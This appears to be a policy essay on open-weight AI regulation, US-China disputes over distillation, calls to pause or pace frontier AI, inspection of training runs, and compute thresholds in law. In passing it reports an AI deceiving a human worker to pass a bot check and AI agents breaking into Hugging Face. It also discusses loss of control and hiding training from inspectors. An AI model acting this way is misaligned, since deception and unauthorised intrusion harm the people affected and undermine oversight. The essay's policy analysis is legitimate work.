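A sceptic and someone who expects AI to cause extinction can agree on whether a developer can recall its weights, how many months open models trail closed ones, and whether a filter works. They can also agree that fake sexual images harm people. Their disagreement matters when they decide how much the worst case should count, and Commey's model takes that judgment as an input.

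Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $10 billion in benefits but add a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe, and we value each life at $10 million. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected cost is $100 million, and publishing looks worthwhile. If it would kill all eight billion, the expected cost is $800 billion, even before counting future generations. A sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100 million would calculate an expected cost of $800 million and choose to publish, but no existing test can distinguish between the two probabilities.

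There is less evidence about loss of control than about misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That may not reassure a reader focused on risk, since releasing weights is irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) similarly argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the absence of a catastrophe from misuse so far does not show that open models are safe.

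However, fear of losing control of a model is not always a reason to keep its weights closed. Publishing the weights lets outsiders look for hidden problems, and someone who worries mainly that a model could escape before release may care more about which models companies train than about which they publish.

Someone whose worst fear is a wave of ransomware, rather than extinction, could also support delaying a release, because a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot take an open one back. Waiting is worthwhile if further tests might change the decision and the expected harm avoided is greater than the benefits lost in the meantime. In 2019 OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 before it published the largest version.

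## Who wanted to restrict open weights, and who opposed it

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 voluntarily. In the autumn of 2023, governments began to consider whether they should ever require developers to withhold a model, and supporters of open models organised in response. On 31 October, the day after Biden told the Commerce Department to study the subject in an executive order, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its signatories included LeCun and Ng. The statement calls for openness, transparency and broad access to be "a global priority", a phrase that the extinction statement had used five months earlier. The signatories concede that malicious people can abuse open models, but say the same is true of proprietary ones. They call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight private control can protect society.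 Few supporters of restrictions had gone that far. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, had suggested withholding only the weights of potentially dangerous frontier models.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, conducted the study. In March 2024, during the public consultation, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. NTIA's report that July found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the marginal risk and remain able to act. However, if the government waits for evidence, the weights will already be public when the evidence arrives. NTIA's partial answer was to monitor closed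 models, since open ones usually reach the same abilities some months later.

In January 2025, the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. Trump's Commerce Department began to rescind the rule in May, according to Gomes. Two months later, Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to publish weights but left the decision to them. The plan argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard for business and research around the world. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments promoting openness have left its risks largely unaddressed.

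The argument from geostrategic value can also support restrictions, because Chinese open models could become the standard instead of American ones. That same summer, the Commerce Department drafted rules to protect American supply chains from Chinese models. Advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked the draft, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

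### Kimi K3 and the distillation allegations

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Within a day it had overtaken Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced offering, on a leaderboard for website coding, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that K3 came third in a broader ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that Moonshot admitted it trailed the best closed models. Only people in China could have stopped the release of the weights during the eleven days after the announcement.

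American officials accused Moonshot of theft, saying it had trained K3 on the answers of Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the company had built a platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot denied distilling any other model. The timing also makes the charge less likely, because Fable 5 was still new and Anthropic had switched it off for nearly three weeks in June. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably had no effect on K3. He was not neutral, since his company, Interconnects AI, later signed the industry's letter in defence of open weights. But Dean Ball of OpenAI, a company with good reason to complain about copying, also doubted that distillation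 could explain K3's performance.

There is stronger evidence that Chinese companies in general rely on distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the answers of American models. In October, Anthropic announced new defences against this. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, they reduced the reasoning text a copier could extract by 90 to 99%. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that in late November Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because of such defences. If so, Z.ai had presumably been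 gaining something from distillation.

### What each restriction could reach

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's export blacklist. American suppliers need a licence, which is hard to get, to sell to a company on it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but the administration held back for fear of angering Beijing. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a laboratory's models. It probably would not do so for published weights, because export controls cover what Americans send abroad, and someone who downloads a model sends nothing. Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face used the company's GLM 5.2 model to investigate the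 July break-in. A listing can still deprive a company of American chips and cloud services, and it may deter customers whose lawyers are cautious.

The president could go further by declaring a national emergency and forbidding commercial transactions that involve Chinese models. That would stop payments and contracts, but a free download requires neither. The emergency-powers law also exempts informational materials, which helped TikTok block a ban in court in 2020. Judges would have to decide whether the exemption covers weights.

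Another option was to regulate the companies that host open models. In 2025 the administration considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Few hosts would give such a guarantee, so the order would have kept most American customers from using a model as large as K3, which hardly anyone can run at home. It would not have affected small models on private computers or hosts in other countries.

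Procurement rules cover only what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Nick LaLota introduced in the House on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Department of Defense. That ban would also cover "derivative models", which developers make from a banned model by methods such as fine-tuning or distillation. A supplier may not know that its product contains one because, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes, people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, an American company, built the model in its popular coding tool Cursor on a version of the Chinese model Kimi.

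In November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies to post their use of Chinese models on their websites. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without banning it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). One likely target was Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The rule would work only if companies knew which models their suppliers use.

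The US government has direct authority over American developers and could apply export controls to the weights they publish. A developer would then have to check who was downloading its model, which would end open access, as another analysis in Just Security points out. Export controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

None of these measures affects copies on private computers. Finding those copies would require the searches of personal computers that Howard warned about in 2023. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at chokepoints, most obviously the supply of chips for training the next model.

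### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Nvidia organised the industry's response, an open letter dated 24 July. The company sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it profits when models spread, whoever made them. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the first 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mozilla, the French developer Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX and the delivery company DoorDash, which the two House committees were investigating over its use of Kimi.

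OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, only days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described the two companies as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open weights. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that Ball had called open weights "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow progress. But OpenAI had published open weights itself, its spokesperson had already said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness", and the letter's requests would have done OpenAI little harm.

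Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Both sides wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against illicit distillation. The signatories also defended distillation as a normal technique, while Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because attackers are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He admitted that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

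The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that if more teams have open models, more weaknesses will be found and fixed. Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where he expected defences to take years. Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 supports the signatories, but only on computer security, and the signatories did not discuss biology.

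They also disagree about safeguards. The signatories expect a broad community to examine open models and develop protections, as programmers have done for open-source software. That comparison is limited because nobody can find a fault in a model by reading its trillions of numbers, as a programmer can by reading source code. Amodei was less hopeful, but cited work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on new training methods that might make open models safer.

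Amodei and the signatories differed most over testing. Amodei wanted mandatory tests, before release, of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend). The signatories praised evaluation but did not ask for it to be compulsory, and they wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas tests before release are meant to find harms that nobody has demonstrated yet. Amodei did not specify what should happen to an open model that failed. He admitted that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part, and he thought it might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons.

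Critics called Amodei's position a ban by other means. The headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) goes on to say that the company just wants to ban everything that makes those models good. Masnick regards distillation as a form of learning, much like training on other people's books. Anthropic had done that with pirated copies before paying a large settlement to authors. Just Security called the plan an "indirect way of eliminating" Anthropic's main open competitors, and Sacks again accused the company of protecting its business. Yet the Just Security article also called for every capable model to pass safety tests before entering the American market, which is stricter than anything Amodei spelled out in his reply.

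The critics were partly right about the effects. Chip controls and defences against distillation mainly affect the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models, and by November both threatened to slow those companies. But neither measure makes it illegal to publish or use a model, or restricts a company that trains its own model on chips it can legally buy. The testing requirement could come closer to a ban, because passing is usually harder for an open model.

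Other writers took positions between the letter and a ban. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea, but argues that this does not mean they should be exempt from duties to reduce risk. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving AI companies the relief from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

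### What Washington had done by December 2026

At the start of December 2026, American companies could still legally download, host and use Chinese open-weight models, and American developers could publish their own. The White House's framework for working with developers before they release models, which Axios described in August, explicitly does not restrict open models after release. According to Zhou, no Entity List action had followed the distillation allegations by mid-October, and AsiaOne reported on 20 November that officials had not yet punished Chinese AI companies. The two procurement bans were still bills. Reuters had also found a Chinese model on a US government website, where it helped people search proposed federal regulations.

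The National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency had issued a joint warning in September, and the two House committees had published their report on 20 November. The report cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. It also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. If those accounts are right, they are better evidence of danger than anything NTIA had in 2024. They also support Amodei's point about bans, since a rule for American businesses would not have stopped whoever attacked the Korean banks.

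The strongest measure Washington took was a Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November and effective from 19 November, to stop Chinese AI companies from renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Renting had let them use the chips without importing them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing. The rule does not restrict K3, which people had been downloading since July.

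China may limit the supply of new open-weight models before the United States does. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a Chinese plan to release basic models freely, review frontier models for security, and keep the most sensitive ones within China.

### How China changed the argument and the alliances

In 2023, most people who wanted to restrict open weights argued that a capable model could help a terrorist or escape human control, and its developer's nationality hardly mattered. The July 2026 fight began with accusations that a Chinese company had stolen American technology. In their foreword to the November report, the chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and the government later paid billions to remove. They worry mainly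 about dependence on Beijing, but also about hacking. The industry letter mentions neither extinction nor China, although the models officials wanted to restrict were Chinese.

Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023. In his reply, he said his primary concern was that authoritarian governments, above all China's, could build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. Misuse and alignment were secondary concerns. Permanent domination by one government can count as an existential catastrophe, so he had not entirely given up his earlier worry. But he thought that whether China published its weights was "irrelevant" to his primary concern, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army.

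These arguments brought together people who had been opponents. In 2023 LeCun had accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of helping to get open research banned, but in 2026 both companies signed the same letter as Meta. Mozilla, which had campaigned against concentrated power in AI, signed alongside Microsoft and Amazon. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in Biden's White House, feared losing Chinese models for research, which put him closer to Sacks than to the Trump officials who favoured restrictions. On chips, Anthropic was on the same side as Republican critics of China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

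The new reason for restriction also leads to a different policy. If the problem is dependence on China, the remedy is a good American open-weight model, and the first heading among the House committees' recommendations is "Build the American Alternative". Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Replacing Kimi with Beam's successors would do little for people who fear that a sufficiently capable open model could help start a pandemic, because an American company cannot recall weights it has released either.

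## Calls to pause or slow AI development

Rules about publishing weights do not affect models that a company or an army trains but does not release. People who fear such models have asked developers to slow or stop training them. Four of these requests drew wide attention between 2023 and 2026.

The first call was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded. It drew more than 31,000 signatures. In October 2025 the institute published a second call, a single sentence asking for a prohibition on superintelligence, or AI vastly more capable than humans. Anthropic's own Anthropic Institute published the third, *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies issued the statement "Pacing the Frontier".

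| Request | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The laboratories, or governments if they refused | The passing of time, ideally with shared safety rules in place |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Not specified | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
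| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development, if rivals verifiably stopped too | Not specified | Developers, through checks that did not yet exist | A condition agreed in advance |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Left open | Left open, though Washington would help to build the tools | Left open |

The 2025 statement goes furthest, calling for a global ban rather than the temporary pause requested in the 2023 letter, as a signatory explained in Asia Times. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the first 50,000 signatories, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. The Future of Life Institute listed harms ranging from lost jobs and liberties to extinction, so people could sign for different reasons.

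The ban would be hard to apply because a company would have to know before training whether a model would count as superintelligence, and the statement sets no threshold. It is also unclear how much agreement would count as the consensus needed to lift the ban, given that researchers' estimates of the danger ranged from 0% to 70% in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

### Why the 2023 letter did not stop training

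The Future of Life Institute believed that the laboratories would like to pause but felt too much competitive pressure to do so. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), it argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. No leading laboratory made such a commitment. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

The letter's signatories had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to a pause. As news of the letter broke, the British government published a white paper that promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation", according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. No government imposed a moratorium. By September, the six months had passed, and the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*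 (2023) called for regulation.

Critics said a pause would let other countries catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building a system nobody can control. The first argument has since weakened. In June 2026, Sacks put the American lead over China at only six to nine months and said "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

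In a newer reply, *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which slower research would not remove. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less advanced American models to distil or steal. This second point is a better answer to the fear that China would overtake the United States than to the fear that it would catch up, because Chinese companies could still close the gap during an American pause, even with no new models to copy.

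Another objection is that a pause could lead to a sudden jump in the size of training runs if developers keep buying chips. Suppose the largest run doubles in size every six months, from 1 unit to 2 and then 4 over a year. If everyone stops training for that year but keeps buying chips, the next run can go straight from 1 to 4. Nobody will have studied a model of size 2, which might have revealed a problem in a milder form. But the model of size 4 arrives no sooner than it would have without the pause, and researchers have had a year to prepare. Whether the pause is worthwhile then depends on how much they can learn about safety without the newer model. A limit on how fast training may grow after the pause would avoid the jump. The 2023 signatories had endorsed such a limit, quoting OpenAI's suggestion that developers might agree to one.

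The signatories also wanted the pause to be verifiable, but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not explain how anyone would verify it. The institute suggested using training computation as a proxy for a model's power and pausing runs above some threshold. This would determine which runs had to stop but not who would look for them. The institute cited as a precedent the biologists who halted some experiments on recombinant DNA before agreeing on safety rules at Asilomar in 1975, though they had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

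Some critics thought the letter exaggerated AI's abilities. Its first footnote cites a paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru and others, who rejected the letter as hype. The institute answered that people could doubt human-level AI and still worry about AI. Researchers had shown that a drug-design model could propose new chemical weapons, and GPT-4 had tricked a worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. These examples support rules for existing systems but are weaker reasons to stop training larger ones.

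### The coordination problem

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to a problem in game theory. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. Each developer ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking listed first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

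A does better by racing whether B slows (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

Verification can change this. Treat the rankings as amounts, and suppose that B slows but will start racing again if it catches A cheating, which leaves A with 2. If the chance of catching A in time is *p*, A can expect this much from cheating:

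4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p

When *p* is above one half, that is less than the 3 that A gets by keeping the agreement. Inspectors therefore don't have to be perfect, but they do have to catch A before it builds a decisive lead.

The table is also based on the assumption that winning the race is desirable. A developer that thinks the winner would probably lose control of its own model might rank racing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then want to slow down if it trusted its rival to do the same. Anthropic's promise has this form, since the company expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. A sceptic who sees no disaster to avoid would fill in the table differently, because slowing together would only delay the benefits and paying inspectors to enforce the delay would make no sense.

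### What a verifiable slowdown would need

Inspectors would first have to count the chips. Anthropic gives no method for this, but only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a register could track each one from the factory to a data centre. Small errors in the count would be tolerable. If each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second, a developer with 10,000 hidden chips would need about 230 days for a training run of 10^26 operations. With 100,000 chips it would need 23 days, but they would draw well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The scale of AI's computing infrastructure complicates monitoring, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes, but it also makes the largest sites easier to find.

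Next, inspectors would have to learn what the chips are doing. A developer could declare each large training run and keep records of it, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the calculations to see whether the results match the records. Research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough detail.

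Checking large training runs would miss much of what worried people in 2026, which was AI that helps build its successors. That work includes writing code and running many small experiments, often on the same chips that serve customers. Parrack's idea of capping the computing power spent on research, while leaving companies free to sell their models, would require inspectors to tell the two uses apart, and they would probably need people inside the company to do it. They would also have no way to count a better training method that a researcher has only thought of.

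The parties would then have to agree on what would trigger a pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* based its trigger on model size. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed using tests for dangerous abilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. A test-based trigger might appeal to sceptics, who could expect the tests never to trigger a pause. But developers would have an incentive to test less rigorously, so someone else would have to judge the results.

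Finally, the agreement must specify how the pause ends. A fixed date is easy to apply, but it arrives whether or not anyone has solved the problem. A condition such as proof of safety avoids that, but can turn the pause into a ban if nobody can meet it. Anthropic says only that a credible pause must specify what lifts it and who decides whether that has happened. It points out that arms-control treaties have solved comparable problems, but the inspections and trust behind them took decades to build, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

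### How "Pacing the Frontier" won support

The July 2026 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories wanted to be able to pause later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

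In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Mowshowitz says the letter's wording let people sign despite disagreeing about whether to slow AI development and how dangerous it might be. The letter separates preparing for a slowdown from ordering one, avoids the words "pause" and "stop", and does not say how bad the danger might be. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory promised to fight against pausing forever.

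Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). A rough count, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, found that only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Senior researchers were much better represented, but the signatures do not show what most staff thought.

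The AI Daily Brief reported that critics had accused the signatories of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, and had asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Anthropic had already said in June that one laboratory pausing alone would mainly change who was ahead. That does not explain why the leading companies could not agree to pause together, but part of the reason is that competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

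Anthropic's June text had met similar suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the text appeared days after the company had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Jeremy Howard, in a post reproduced by Willison, said that a lab worried about self-improving AI should stop using its own top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He thought this would by definition keep the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. Still, he identified a real inconsistency in warning about AI self-improvement while continuing to speed it up.

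Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the July statement was progress but far too soft. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. He also objected to the suggestion that security measures and oversight could contain AI once it was rapidly improving itself, and wanted the signatories to ask for an option to stop before that happened. Mowshowitz agreed with him on the substance but thought many people would not have signed a statement that used the word "stop".

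### From the option to slow down to a speed limit

In an earlier essay, Amodei had called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours that Saturday.

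Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic immediately committed to this and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei also wanted agreements with China, starting with a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons. He thought a speed limit on self-improving AI would be the hardest to negotiate, but argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

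Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed calls for a slowdown. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, suspected that the ministry was reacting to the prospect of American containment, and that China might change its position if its own models began to show catastrophic risks. They also noted that the companies had not agreed on what slowing down meant. It could mean limiting models' abilities, computing power, or the share of a company's resources that goes into new systems.

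Anthropic chose its own definition on 30 November. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A fixed wait matters more as progress speeds up. If a company takes 120 days to produce each new generation, 14 more days lengthen the cycle by about 12%. If AI cuts the work to 14 days, the same wait doubles the length of the cycle.

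Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before putting a new model to work on its successor. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. The payoff table would lead one to expect this gap, since a company that waits voluntarily loses time while its rivals keep working. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists this speed limit as the fourth of five principles that Amodei wants legislators to adopt, after risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. At the start of December it was still a proposal, and OpenAI, Google and every Chinese developer remained free to use a new model to work on its successor the same day.

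## Compute thresholds as a substitute for agreement about danger

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to its own frontier models, and the company decides which models those are. A law needs a definition that no company controls. Since 2023, most laws and bills on the subject have defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, although nobody has shown how much computation makes a model dangerous.

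### Counting the operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this choice. The training compute figure is available before training, when there is no model to test. It also roughly tracks ability, since a model trained with more computation by the same methods usually predicts text better, and better prediction tends to bring other skills. A cloud provider can check the total from the chips its customer used, without seeing how the model works.

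Rules that apply only above a compute threshold also spare small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at optimistic 2024 rental prices, the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and those for 10^26 about $70 million. Few start-ups or universities can spend that much on one model.

The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token follows from how training works. When a model predicts a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights (also called parameters), and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

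6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but well below the 10^26 in American laws. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of this size. Many newer models use only some of their weights on each token, and the rule then counts only the weights in use. Kimi K3's total of 2.8 trillion weights is therefore not enough to determine which thresholds it crosses.

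### The thresholds and where they came from

| Law or proposal | Training computation | Test of cost or company size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Notify the government and share test results |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Above 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks |
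| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Above 10^26, with a separate rule for fine-tuning | Training cost above $100 million | Follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information and report incidents |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information and report incidents |
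| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million | Publish reports; large developers also need outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties at two levels of revenue and AI spending | Publish reports, pass audits, obey emergency orders |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Above 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Submit to outside evaluation; government can block or deter unsafe models |

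Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complains that none of the policies explained why it chose its number. Heim and Koessler infer the reasons from the compute used to train the largest models at the time. Biden's order set its threshold above those models, at 10^26 operations, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested three months earlier. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model over that threshold. The European threshold was set to include the largest models, those of about GPT-4's size. Both thresholds are round numbers based on the largest models of 2023, not measurements of where danger begins.

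Lawmakers kept using the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order after the order ended. California and New York adopted it, as did both federal bills and a bill the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A shared threshold makes it easier for companies to comply with several laws, but its repeated adoption is not evidence that it is the right one.

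### What a number settles

The duties attached to a threshold of 10^26 training operations range from notifying the government to obeying an order to stop. People who disagree about the danger can accept the same threshold, without saying how likely they think a catastrophe is, because it affects only a few rich companies.

Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds who later joined OpenAI, still saw some use for them. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he calls the threshold in Biden's order a plausible first draft because its basic purpose was to make OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talk to the government about their plans. But he thought thresholds would probably be ineffective for rules that could impose real costs on developers. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the company loses far more when the rule keeps that model off the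 market than when it only requires a report.

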